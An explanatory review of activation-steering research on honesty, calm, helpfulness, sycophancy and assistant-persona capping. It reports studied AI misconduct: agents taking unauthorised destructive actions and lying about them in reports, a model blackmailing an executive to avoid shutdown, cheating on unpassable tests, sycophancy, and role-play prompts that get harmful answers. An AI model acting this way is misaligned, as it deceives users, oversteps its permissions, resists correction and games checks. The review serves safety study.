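The sweep stopped while the model was still lying in two out of five cases, so it doesn't show what too much of this steering would do. Huan and colleagues warn that larger coefficients can make answers less coherent or relevant, but give no figures. Herbster and colleagues also raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty on MASK from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2 percent with three methods, one of which steers to a target projection.

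Honesty can also conflict with the task. In another experiment, Huan and colleagues had a model sell a product with known flaws to a simulated buyer over three rounds. Steering toward honesty lowered sales, but it gave better trade-offs between honesty and sales than changing the seller's personality through the prompt. If sales fell because the model stopped deceiving the buyer, the drop is the intended result, though a developer might count it as a harm.

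### Agents that report on their own misconduct

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested honesty steering on Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model with public weights. The model worked as an agent with simulated tools. In each case it had taken an unauthorised action, such as stopping a computer cluster that another team had reserved, and then had to report to the user. A second model marked the report as false if it contradicted the log.

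To find the direction, the researchers sampled many reports from the same point in an episode and subtracted the average activation for false reports from the average for honest ones. Both groups had the same history, so differences between tasks cancelled out. They repeated this for 87 episodes and averaged the results. One unit of steering strength adds the gap between honest and false reports along this direction at each of five layers.

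| Strength | False reports, unsteered | False reports, steered | Runs with a report, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 73% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 78% | 86% |
| 4 | 73% | 65% | 87% |
| 6 | 72% | 67% | 90% |
| 8 | 73% | 43% | 77% |

Of the strengths tested, only 8 gave a large benefit. Steering had little effect up to a strength of 6, and above 8, steering at all of the layers destroyed the reports.

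On new episodes at a steering strength of 8, the false-report rate was 45 percent with the honesty direction and 67 percent with a random direction of equal strength. Thirty reports were false only with the random direction, and 11 were false only with the honesty direction. The reduction is clearly due to the honesty direction, but the steered agent still lied in nearly half of its reports.

The agent also produced usable reports less often, in 80 percent of runs compared with 96 percent under the random direction. In a second set of 196 episodes, the output grew from 412 tokens to between 642 and 766, and the steered reports failed a quality check the researchers had set in advance.

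A report that never mentions the unauthorised action counts as an omission rather than a lie, so silence can improve this score, much as "no comment" improves a truth score. In the second set of episodes, false reports fell by 25 points, from 77 to 52 percent, but honest disclosures rose by only 13 points, from 11 to 24 percent. If both measures cover the same reports, almost half of the improvement came from reports that left the action out.

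Steering only the private reasoning before the report worked about as well as steering both the reasoning and the report, but steering only the report made the model repeat itself. An earlier attempt used a cruder direction, which averaged honest and false reports across different episodes, and at most 37 percent of those runs produced a report. In the other runs, the model went over its violation in its private reasoning but never wrote to the user, so whatever honesty the steering produced did not help them.

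The benefit also didn't carry over to every situation. When Fayyazi and colleagues let episodes continue after the violation, the agent lied in other ways, and with the same steering the false-report rate went from 48 to 60 percent.

### Pushing away from cheating

A direction for a related trait hints at a reversal. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) built a direction for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases. They then had Qwen3.5-27B write short stories in which a character has something to lose by answering a question honestly. Negative coefficients steer away from cheating. The table gives the number of lies in 20 stories for each combination.

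| The character is asked about | −16 | −8 | 0 | +16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exaggerated résumé | 18 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| A stereo that broke out of warranty | 5 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| A school play he missed | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| A loaf of bread his parents took back | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| A car she may have seen someone scrape | 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| A cheap gift passed off as an expensive one | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
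| All six | 32 | 35 | 40 | 67 |

In the résumé story, the strongest steering away from cheating raised the lie rate from 70 to 90 percent. The 90 percent intervals overlap, at 52 to 84 percent without steering and 74 to 97 percent with it. If steering had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still appear about one time in four. Across six stories and several steering strengths, one such result is unsurprising.

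The words most associated with the anti-cheating side of the direction were "confirm", "corroborate" and "correct", so a push toward that side might lead a job candidate to confirm a false claim. But in the play and gift stories, lying also means saying yes, and the strongest push reduced lying there. The overall trend supports the simpler reading that steering away from cheating makes characters somewhat more honest. The experiment measures only what fictional characters say, so it doesn't show whether the model itself is honest with a user.

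### Is there evidence of excess honesty?

An overly honest model might confess to things it didn't do, reveal private information nobody asked for, or be needlessly blunt. These honesty-steering experiments didn't measure any of those behaviors. The documented harms are lost content and broken text. Strong steering toward any trait could cause these, so they don't show that a model was too honest.

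Huan and colleagues told a model to be a malicious liar to someone who had baked a bad cake. When they steered it toward malice alone, the model said that lead paint in the batter was causing brain damage. It dropped that invented claim when they also steered it toward honesty, but it still called the cake disgusting and blamed the baker's incompetence. The prompt and the malice direction explain the tone of this second answer, though it looks like bluntness.

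Evidence from prompting suggests a different problem. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in situations where honesty conflicts with confidentiality and with finishing a task. Adding an instruction to be honest didn't cause oversharing, since disclosure of a private preference stayed near zero. It made agents slightly more truthful at best, with false claims falling from 30 to 28. But the cases where agents admitted in their reasoning that a claim was false fell from 21 to 12, so more false claims would pass as honest mistakes. If steering had the same effect, a test that relies on the model's stated reasoning could show a large gain in honesty even though users heard almost as many false claims.

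*AntiPaSTO* (2026) uses a simple check for steering that is too broad, which is to ask the steered model about arbitrary preferences, such as whether to choose blue or red, and count any shift as an unwanted effect. This check would reveal a side effect, but it wouldn't detect a false confession.

False confessions need their own test because of the examples researchers use to build these directions. The agent was always at fault in the mistake scenarios that Herbster and colleagues used and in the episodes of Fayyazi and colleagues, so every honest answer in them admits to something. Subtraction can't separate telling the truth from admitting fault when the two always occur together, and strong steering could therefore make a model apologise for an error it never made. Researchers could test this by giving the steered model a log in which nothing went wrong and asking what happened.

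## Helpfulness, warmth and calm that weaken other safeguards

Steering a model toward one good trait can damage another while the text stays fluent. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview as a coding agent, early versions sometimes took unauthorised actions that were hard to undo. They deleted files, overwrote another developer's branch, or changed a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. Steering toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made such actions more common. A coherence score wouldn't reveal the problem, because each action is a valid command.

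### Calm and destructive actions

To measure the effect, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before that action, and had the model continue. The researchers repeated this while adding emotion, persona and sparse autoencoder directions to the activations at every token. For each continuation, they checked whether the model wrote out reasoning before acting and whether it did something destructive.

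The model was generally less likely to take destructive actions when it stopped to reason. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" reduced this deliberation and increased destructive actions. Steering toward frustration or paranoia, or along persona directions for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions.

Anthropic found the emotion results somewhat unexpected. It suspects a parallel with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act in a bad mood. Positive emotion directions may push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and think, which usually means considering the risks. The drop in deliberation fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because steering could change deliberation and destructive actions separately.

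It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from adding calm. The published chart shows only the difference between steering toward a direction and steering away from it. Steering away from calm may have made the model more careful than usual, which would account for part of that difference. Every session had originally ended in a destructive action, so the results apply to risky moments, not to ordinary coding work.

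The same pattern appeared without steering. Anthropic compared the turns just before a destructive action with the turns just before a harmless pause for thought in similar sessions. Before destructive actions, activations were higher on average along the positive emotion directions and lower along the negative emotion and careful persona directions. These activations were unaltered and so within the model's natural range, which means that keeping every projection within that range wouldn't rule out this kind of harm. This comparison shows only a correlation, though. The steered runs provide the causal evidence, but the system card doesn't give their steering strengths, so we can't tell whether they also stayed within the natural range.

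Later training seems to have made the model more careful. Emotion directions were about as active in the final model as in the pretrained base model, but the careful persona directions were more active in the final model. Anthropic ran the steering experiment on an earlier version in which destructive actions were more of a problem, and believes they are much rarer and less severe in the final version.

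### Situations where calm helps

Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward calm reduced misconduct in two tests by Sofroniew and colleagues. In the first, the model played a company's assistant that was about to be shut down and knew that the executive responsible was having an affair. It never blackmailed the executive when steered toward calm at a strength of 0.05, or 5 percent of the average activation norm, but did so in 66 percent of runs when steered away from calm at the same strength. In the second, the model had to write code to pass tests that no legitimate solution could pass. It cheated about 65 percent of the time when steered away from calm and about 10 percent of the time when steered strongly toward it.

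Anthropic has suggested, based on this research, that strengthening representations of calm could make models less likely to write hacky code. The Mythos Preview result is a reason for caution. The two findings come from different models and may involve different faults. In the Sonnet tests, the model was under pressure from a threat or a failing task, and calm may have relieved that pressure. In the Mythos sessions, the model met an obstacle and pushed on when it should have consulted the user, and calm may have removed what hesitation it had. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require putting the same model in both kinds of situation.

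Some of the Sonnet results match the Mythos ones. Steering Sonnet away from nervousness increased blackmail, and the model voiced few of the moral reservations it usually expressed without steering, even when it went on to blackmail. Nervousness seems to restrain both models. But steering Sonnet toward either happy or sad reduced blackmail, so positive emotion isn't dangerous in general.

Steering Sonnet 4.5 toward happy, loving or calm made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user said that their paintings predicted the future and that they were now afraid to paint disasters. The unsteered model politely explained how people notice coincidences and forget misses, and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With the loving direction at 0.1, the model called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user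 to paint joy and healing. At −0.1, it gave much the same explanation as the unsteered model, but more bluntly. With calm at −0.1, it swore at the user and told them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

On this evidence, a developer who strengthened a model's calm to reduce cheating would also need to check for flattery, because tests of cheating alone would show only the improvement.

### Fewer mistaken refusals, less resistance to manipulation

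In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied what else changes when a model is made more helpful by steering it to refuse fewer harmless requests. They steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

Goyal and Daumé used three tests of specificity, meaning whether steering changes only what it is supposed to change. General specificity requires the model to keep its fluency and its ability on unrelated tasks. Control specificity requires it to keep closely related good behaviour, here refusing plainly harmful requests. Robust specificity requires it to keep the same good behaviour when conditions change, for example when someone words a harmful request to get around its refusals. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed, two had included a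 test of control specificity and none had included a test of robustness.

The table shows the results before and after steering with a difference of means. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, and higher scores mean greater safety.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU accuracy | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, manipulative requests |
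|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

All four models became more willing to answer harmless requests and easier to manipulate. Changes in the other columns were mostly small. MMLU accuracy fell 7 points on the larger Llama model, but Goyal and Daumé report that this drop isn't statistically significant. The smaller Llama model became significantly less safe on plain harmful requests.

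They tried five methods of building the direction on each model, and safety under manipulation fell in all 20 combinations, by between 5 and 30 points. Four of the methods can include examples of correct refusals, but including them made little difference. The fifth method removes part of the true refusal direction from the steering vector. It did somewhat better on some models, but safety still fell by 25 points on the larger Llama.

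Their method for choosing the steering strength couldn't have prevented this. They picked the strength that gave the largest gap between how often the model answered harmless requests and how often it answered plainly harmful ones, which is a sensible way to limit both needless refusals and harmful answers. But the validation set contained no manipulative requests, so a setting could score well and still leave the model much easier to manipulate. The study also doesn't show how resistance to manipulation changes with steering strength, so a weaker setting might have preserved more of it.

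Goyal and Daumé looked at activations to find out why only the manipulative requests were badly affected. In a two-dimensional plot, harmful requests with manipulative wording lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region therefore affects both the harmless requests and the manipulative ones.

The danger scores from the earlier refusal example illustrate this. As before, the model refuses requests that score above 0, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. If the model refuses 97 percent of plain harmful requests and 55 percent of manipulative ones, the two groups have mean scores of about 1.9 and 0.1. Lowering every score by 0.4 reduces the refusal rate for plain requests only to 93 percent, but reduces the rate for manipulative ones to 39 percent, because many more of them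 were just above the cutoff.

On Llama 3.1 8B, safety on manipulative requests fell 28 points, to 27 percent. An equal push on every request could explain a little over half of that drop, and the rest suggests that steering affected manipulative requests more than plain ones. This estimate is rough because it depends on a 4-point change in safety on plain requests, which could be noise.

Steering toward a different good trait had the same effect. Goyal and Daumé steered the models to rely on the text supplied with a question when it contradicted what they had learned in training. On Llama 3.1 8B, correct use of the supplied text rose from 35 to 52 percent, and accuracy without any text barely changed, from 49 to 48 percent. When the text was on the same topic but irrelevant to the question, however, accuracy fell from 46 to 25 percent, and Qwen's fell from 25 to 4 percent. A model asked who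 won a basketball championship in 1994 might name the 1996 winner because the text mentioned it. The earlier experiment that steered a small model to rely on supplied text found little harm at moderate strengths, but its tests of recall and exam accuracy wouldn't have revealed this mistake.

### Side effects across seven areas

Goyal and Daumé decided in advance which related behaviours to check. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range in *SteeringSafety*, using 17 datasets in seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, honesty and factual accuracy, and moral and political judgement. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to be less biased, to hallucinate less, or to comply with harmful requests, and then measured the other behaviours.

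They combine the side effects into one score, the square root of the average squared change across the datasets outside the target area. For example, changes of 2, −2 and 10 points give a score of 6. Squaring gives large changes extra weight and treats improvements and losses alike, so a high score means steering had large side effects, but not necessarily harmful ones. For political views, neither direction counts as better.

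Side effects were largest on social behaviours and on moral and political judgement, whichever trait the researchers steered. Social behaviours included sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and needlessly prolonging conversations. The highest scores in these areas exceeded 10 percent on Llama and were around 5 percent on the other two models. Reasoning scores stayed below 2 percent.

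When Siu and colleagues steered models to reduce hallucination, specifically answers that contradict the supplied text, Gemma's political answers moved to the left and Llama's moved to the right. In one setting, Llama also became more biased, less moral and more willing to comply with harmful requests. The paper also reports a loss of up to 76 percent on social behaviours, but this is the worst case across all steering targets, including harmful compliance, so we can't use it to predict the effect of steering toward a good trait.

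Steering didn't always improve the target trait either. Siu and colleagues divide the gain on that trait by the side-effect score, which can't be negative. For hallucination on Gemma, this ratio was negative with four of the five steering methods, so those methods must have made hallucination worse as well as causing side effects.

Siu and colleagues normally discarded any steering direction that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary prompts. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. The safeguard takes little compute, but the large effects on social behaviours and political views occurred even with it, so small changes on ordinary prompts don't guarantee small changes on prompts involving flattery or moral dilemmas.

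### Suppressing a bad trait during training

Another way to strengthen a good trait is to steer away from its opposite. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to maths questions, and the models unexpectedly picked up all three traits. Steering against the traits while the trained models were running reduced them, but it also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general ability.

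The researchers then tried steering the model toward the bad trait during training and removing the steering afterwards, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine. The steering supplies the trait that the model needs to match the flawed data, so training is less likely to build it into the weights. The method kept the traits low with little or no loss on MMLU.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* compares steering a model at run time with steering it during training. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6 to 93 percent, but it also became more likely to make things up. To bring hallucination back to its original level, steering at run time needed a coefficient of 2.0 and cut accuracy on the new facts to 37 percent. Steering during training needed a coefficient of 1.25 and left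 accuracy at 79 percent.

The post describes the second loss as minor, but 14 points is substantial for some uses. The first loss is similar to an effect of honesty steering, which sometimes reduced false statements by making models say less. Recently learned facts may resemble guesses inside the model, so steering against guessing could suppress both.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, give a simple mathematical account of steering during training. Let a be the amount of the trait that the weights supply, a₀ its starting value, a† the total amount that best fits the training data, and β the push. Training then settles on the value of a that minimises

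½w(a + β − a†)² + ½ρ(a − a₀)²

where w is the importance of fitting the data and ρ is the model's resistance to change. The push lowers the solution by wβ / (w + ρ).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a₀ = 0, a† = 6, w = 2 and ρ = 1. Ordinary training leaves the model with a trait level of 4. A push of 3 toward the trait during training leaves the level at 2 once the push is removed, while a push of 3 away from the trait leaves it at 6. This explains why adding the same direction increases a trait at run time but reduces the trait the model learns when it is added during training. However, the equation doesn't account for damage to the text, and strong pushes during training did disrupt the models' answers.

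### Less sycophancy, but not more refusal

Wang and colleagues used this method to test whether reducing sycophancy makes a model safer. This is plausible because a less sycophantic model might refuse harmful requests more often. They trained three Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters, on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. During training, they pushed some versions along a sycophancy feature. They removed the push before testing each version on 400 prompts that invite sycophancy and 296 harmful requests.

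Compared with training without a push, sycophancy fell by 53.5 percentage points on the largest model, while refusals of harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points. On the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7.1 points. On the middle model, sycophancy fell substantially and refusals fell slightly. Pushing along randomly chosen features sometimes increased refusals as much or more, so we can't attribute even the largest model's small gain to lower sycophancy.

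Steering in the opposite direction gave a similar result. All three models became more sycophantic, but refusals stayed the same in one, rose slightly in another and fell modestly in the third. In these models, sycophancy was a poor predictor of whether a model would refuse a direct request.

Lower sycophancy did seem to help when users put emotional pressure on the model to comply. Training on sycophantic answers had lowered the refusal rate under pressure by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 points in the smallest, middle and largest models. Adding the push during training raised the rate by 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points compared with training without it. This recovered about 95 percent of the loss in the largest model and more than all of it in the smallest. Wang and colleagues describe the settings they used as exploratory, so these gains need to be confirmed with settings fixed in advance.

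One possible explanation is that models comply with harmful requests for different reasons. Making a model less eager to please should help if it complies because the user is pressing it, but should make little difference if it doesn't treat the request as harmful. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the models recognised harm, so this remains a hypothesis. A developer who steers against flattery should still test refusals separately.

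### When helpfulness becomes sycophancy

Good answers often need agreement and kindness, so neither alone makes an answer sycophantic. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions for sycophancy. The user must express a belief, preference or view of themselves, the answer must shift toward it, and the shift must make the answer less sound, for example by dropping a needed correction. Under this definition, a model that changes its answer because of new evidence isn't sycophantic, and neither is one that comforts an upset user while still correcting them.

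The unsteered and "loving" answers to the painter both acknowledged the user's feelings. Only the loving answer accepted that the paintings might reveal the future, and it left out the ordinary explanation and the suggested test. It meets all three conditions, so in this example steering toward warmth produced sycophancy in fluent text.

Training and prompting have produced related effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points on questions that included a user's belief. Most of the harm therefore occurred even when the user stated no belief. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models. But for most of the models, having a persona often reduced sycophancy compared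 with having none.

In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) steered a trait closer to helpfulness. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that are active when a model is replying to someone rather than continuing a text. They found one such feature by comparing conversational instructions with instructions to continue a passage. Turning it up made the chat version of Gemma 2 9B abandon correct answers more often when challenged, 85 percent of the time instead of 75. The model's score for validating users in accounts of personal conflicts rose from 0.50 to 0.81, and turning up the opposite feature lowered it to 0.41. In the base version of Gemma, the validation score stayed at 0.04 in all three conditions.

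Sun and colleagues conclude that addressing someone leads to sycophancy only after a model has learned to satisfy users. The results mostly support this, though the opposite feature also reduced the share of correct answers that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B abandoned, from 48 percent to 29 percent. They also trained a model to respond to a single user called John. It was about as sycophantic toward people with other names, so the effect didn't depend on who the user was.

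The study doesn't report whether the steered answers became more useful, and a model can reply to someone without helping them. None of these experiments gradually increased steering along a helpfulness direction while measuring both usefulness and sycophancy. They show that warmth can turn into sycophancy, but it is still unknown whether helpfulness does too under stronger steering.

Genuine agreement and sycophancy may be separable inside a model. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work that found distinct directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with directions for critical roles, which its researchers hadn't built for that purpose. In both models, sycophancy fell as the steering strength rose to the chosen value, but the effect wasn't steady over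 the full range of strengths.

A steering direction built specifically to reduce sycophancy can also reduce honest agreement. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed sycophantically 93 percent of the time when the prompt was casual and 5 percent of the time when it was neutral. Steering with a direction built from the casual prompts reduced agreement with correct statements about hard facts by 3 percent in the casual setting and by 30 percent in the neutral one, where there was almost no sycophancy to remove.

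## Holding a trait within limits

Additive steering shifts every token by the same amount, so it can do harm where there is nothing to correct. Other methods first measure each token's projection on the trait direction and change only the tokens outside a limit. A floor raises projections that are too low, and a ceiling lowers those that are too high. A ceiling protects more directly against too much of a good trait, but nearly all the evidence concerns floors and similar rules for low projections.

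### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues developed activation capping to keep models in their usual assistant persona. It sets a floor on a model's activations along the Assistant Axis, a direction that measures how close the model is to that persona.

The researchers listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, with help from Claude Sonnet 4. They wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as one asking for an opinion of people who take credit for others' work. Pairing every prompt with every question gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model labeled each answer as fully, partly or not at all in the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the fully role-played answers to get a single point. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's ordinary answers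 minus the average of these role points, computed separately at each layer.

The axis is close to the direction along which the role points vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models studied. The main difference among the characters is therefore roughly how much they resemble the assistant. In Qwen 3 32B, traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie toward the assistant end, and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" toward the other.

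Ordinary conversations can move a model along this axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, projections stayed high when the user wanted help with code, but fell when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message predicted the projection of the next answer fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but hardly predicted the change from the previous answer. A single message can therefore put the model far from its usual persona, so a floor has to be active on every turn.

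### A floor under the assistant persona

Activation capping changes each activation h to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on it, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 5. For a token with a projection of 1, the difference is −4, which is less than 0, so the formula subtracts −4v. This adds 4v and raises the projection to 5. For a token with a projection of 7, the difference is 2, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

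Despite its name, "capping" here sets a floor on a good trait. It keeps the model from being too unlike the assistant but doesn't limit how much like the assistant it can be. According to a footnote in the paper, replacing min with max gives a ceiling, but Lu and colleagues don't test one.

They found that the floor had to act on several neighbouring layers at once to have a useful effect, which makes sense because each later layer can lower the projection again. Repeating a floor also changes the projection much less than repeating a push. If the layers added nothing of their own and the direction stayed the same, a push of 4 at each of eight layers would add 32 to every projection, while a floor of 5 would raise the token at 1 by 4 at the first layer and make no further change.

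The best results came from layers 46 to 53 of 64 on Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose τ using the projections of the same 912,000 responses that gave them the natural range. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th best balanced reducing harm with preserving abilities. The average ordinary assistant response also lay near the 25th percentile.

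It's unclear which end the percentiles are counted from. Most of these responses came from a model playing something other than its usual self, so ordinary responses should lie near the assistant end, well above the 25th percentile if counted up from the other end. An appendix also describes a limit at the 1st percentile as stricter than one at the 25th, although a floor at the lowest 1 percent would be the weakest of the four. Both details make sense if the percentiles are counted down from the assistant end. About three quarters of the responses would then lie below the floor, and anyone who reproduced the method by counting up would set a much lower one.

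A floor at the average ordinary response also affects ordinary conversations, although Anthropic writes in its summary of the research that the method intervenes only when activations drift beyond a normal range. If about half of ordinary responses have an average projection below the floor, the method must raise the projections of many tokens in conversations where nothing has gone wrong. These changes may be small enough not to matter, which would fit the results on general ability.

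### Fewer harmful answers, with no measured loss of ability

Lu and colleagues tested the floor on 1,100 prompts that pair a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to help with it. Without the floor, 65 to 89 percent of these prompts produced harmful answers, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5 percent when the same questions were asked without a character. The floor reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, though Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50 percent. A 60 percent reduction would still leave 26 to 35 percent of the prompts with harmful answers.

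The researchers also ran four ability tests, covering following instructions (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), school mathematics (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171). They included the emotional intelligence test because they suspected that the floor might weaken a model's social skills. The best settings didn't lower performance, and some settings slightly improved it.

These figures are probably a little optimistic. The researchers compared many combinations of layers and thresholds, chose the best on these same tests, and reported its scores. They also added up the changes across the four ability tests when choosing, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. The tests don't cover the abilities that a floor on assistant-like behaviour seems most likely to harm, such as writing in a character's voice or answering harmless questions while playing a role.

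The case studies offer some reassurance about role-play. In one, the user told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading. With the floor, Qwen stayed in the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legitimate alternatives. In another, a user came to believe they were awakening the model's consciousness and mentioned their family was worried. The unsteered model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the model with the floor hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. The researchers replayed the same user messages to both versions, so the examples don't show how a person would have reacted to the more cautious answers.

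But a normal projection doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how models change during long coding sessions. A model that usually says it has no preferences may, after hours of debugging, say that its favourite language is Python. When the researchers pushed Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis, the projection recovered but the behaviour they measured did not. They also tried inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the expected kind of answer, and this worked on nearly all the models they tried it on. Results with placebo exchanges suggest that much of this effect comes from the interruption rather than the reminder.

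Ding and colleagues used a push rather than a floor, but both methods control only the projection onto the axis. If long sessions change a model in ways the axis doesn't capture, neither method will reverse those changes.

### Too much assistant

Before developing the floor, Lu and colleagues steered models toward the assistant end by adding a vector at a middle layer. Harmful answers became much less common, and refusals rose slightly in some models. Usually the models still responded but shifted to something harmless.

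Some sample answers in the appendix show the drawbacks of this. When Qwen played a hacker and was asked how to avoid detection while exploring unsecured systems, the steered model recommended encryption, multi-factor authentication and following company policy. Llama, playing a scientist who ignores contrary evidence, described a research project on "a specific factor" without naming it. When Qwen played a human trafficker, the steered answer read like advice on recruiting staff, but it still mentioned identifying people who may be vulnerable.

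These answers are fluent and mostly harmless, but they are vague, and the first two don't really answer the question. That may be acceptable when the question is harmful. If the same steering made answers to ordinary questions equally vague, it would be a serious fault, and a test that counts harmful answers wouldn't detect it. The appendix has only a few examples for each model and doesn't give their steering strengths, so it doesn't show at what strength the answers become vague.

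At higher strengths, Qwen also gave nonsensical answers more often when steered along the Assistant Axis than along the direction in which the role points vary most. The paper doesn't say whether this happened when steering toward the assistant, away from it or both. Anthropic says it prefers a floor to constant steering because constant steering could harm the model's abilities, but nobody has measured how far toward the assistant end a model can safely go.

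### Changing only the tokens below a boundary

Herbster and colleagues proposed two rules that decide token by token whether to steer. Both use the boundary m from the classifier that produced the trait direction. A token whose projection onto that direction is above m looks more like the desired responses, and one below m looks more like the opposite.

The first rule steers to a target projection. If a token's projection p is below m, it becomes

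p′ = s, where s = μ₊ + ασ₊

Here μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections for desired responses. The second rule, mirror steering, reflects the token across the boundary:

p′ = p + 2α(m − p)

At α = 1, the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it. A larger α moves it further. Both rules leave tokens at or above m where they are.

The earlier invented example illustrates the differences. Desired responses have a mean projection of 6 and opposite responses have a mean of 2, so the boundary is 4. The three tokens again start at 1, 5 and 7.

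| Rule | Token at 1 | Token at 5 | Token at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push of 4 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Floor at 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Target of 6, if below 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Mirror across 4, if below 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Clamp to 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Push of 4, then ceiling at 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The floor, the target and the mirror all move the bad token and leave the two good ones unchanged. The clamp sets every token to the same value, acting as both a floor and a ceiling, so it lowers even the good token at 7. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) uses a clamp to change how fast a speech model talks. The paper notes that the correction shrinks to zero as a token approaches the target, and that clamping twice has the same effect as clamping once. Removing a direction from the activations, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, is a clamp to 0.

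The three rules that leave good tokens unchanged treat borderline tokens differently. A token at 3.9, just below the boundary, rises by 1.1 under the floor rule, 2.1 under the target rule, and only 0.2 under the mirror rule. A token at 4.1 doesn't move under the target or mirror rule, so under the target rule a difference of 0.2 determines whether a token jumps by 2.1 or stays where it is. The mirror rule avoids this jump, but it reverses the order of the tokens it moves. The worst token, at 1, goes to 7, while a token at 3 goes only to 5.

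### Large corrections to a few tokens

Herbster and colleagues chose much stronger settings for honesty than those in the table. They set the target 36 standard deviations above the mean for honest responses and used α = 4 for the mirror. On the invented scale, the target setting would move the token at 1 to 42, and the mirror setting would move it to 25. Additive steering at the strength they chose, four gaps, would move it to 17, but would also move the good tokens to 21 and 23.

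A target of 36 standard deviations is probably less extreme than it sounds. The researchers calculated the standard deviation from averages over whole responses, which vary less than individual tokens do. If a response had 100 tokens that varied independently, its average would vary only a tenth as much as a single token, so 36 standard deviations of the average would equal 3.6 standard deviations of a token. Real tokens aren't independent, so the true figure would be between 3.6 and 36.

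The average projection can stay fairly close to normal even when some tokens are strongly corrected. During honesty steering on Llama, the average distance from honest responses was about a third as large with the target and mirror rules as with additive steering. For compassion, it was far smaller still. But neither rule has a ceiling or keeps every token within the natural range. The rules limit which tokens are steered, and α sets how far those tokens move.

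For honesty, the chosen values of α were also the highest the researchers tried, for both rules and on both Llama and Qwen3.6-27B. The sweep therefore didn't find the point at which either rule becomes too strong. Higher values could work better or cause a sudden breakdown.

### Honesty, compassion and general ability

The table compares the three methods on Llama-3.3-70B under instructions to be deceptive or dismissive. The judge scores the trait and coherence out of 100. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU.

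| Trait | Method | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | No steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2% |
| Honesty | Additive | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Honesty | Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Honesty | Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |
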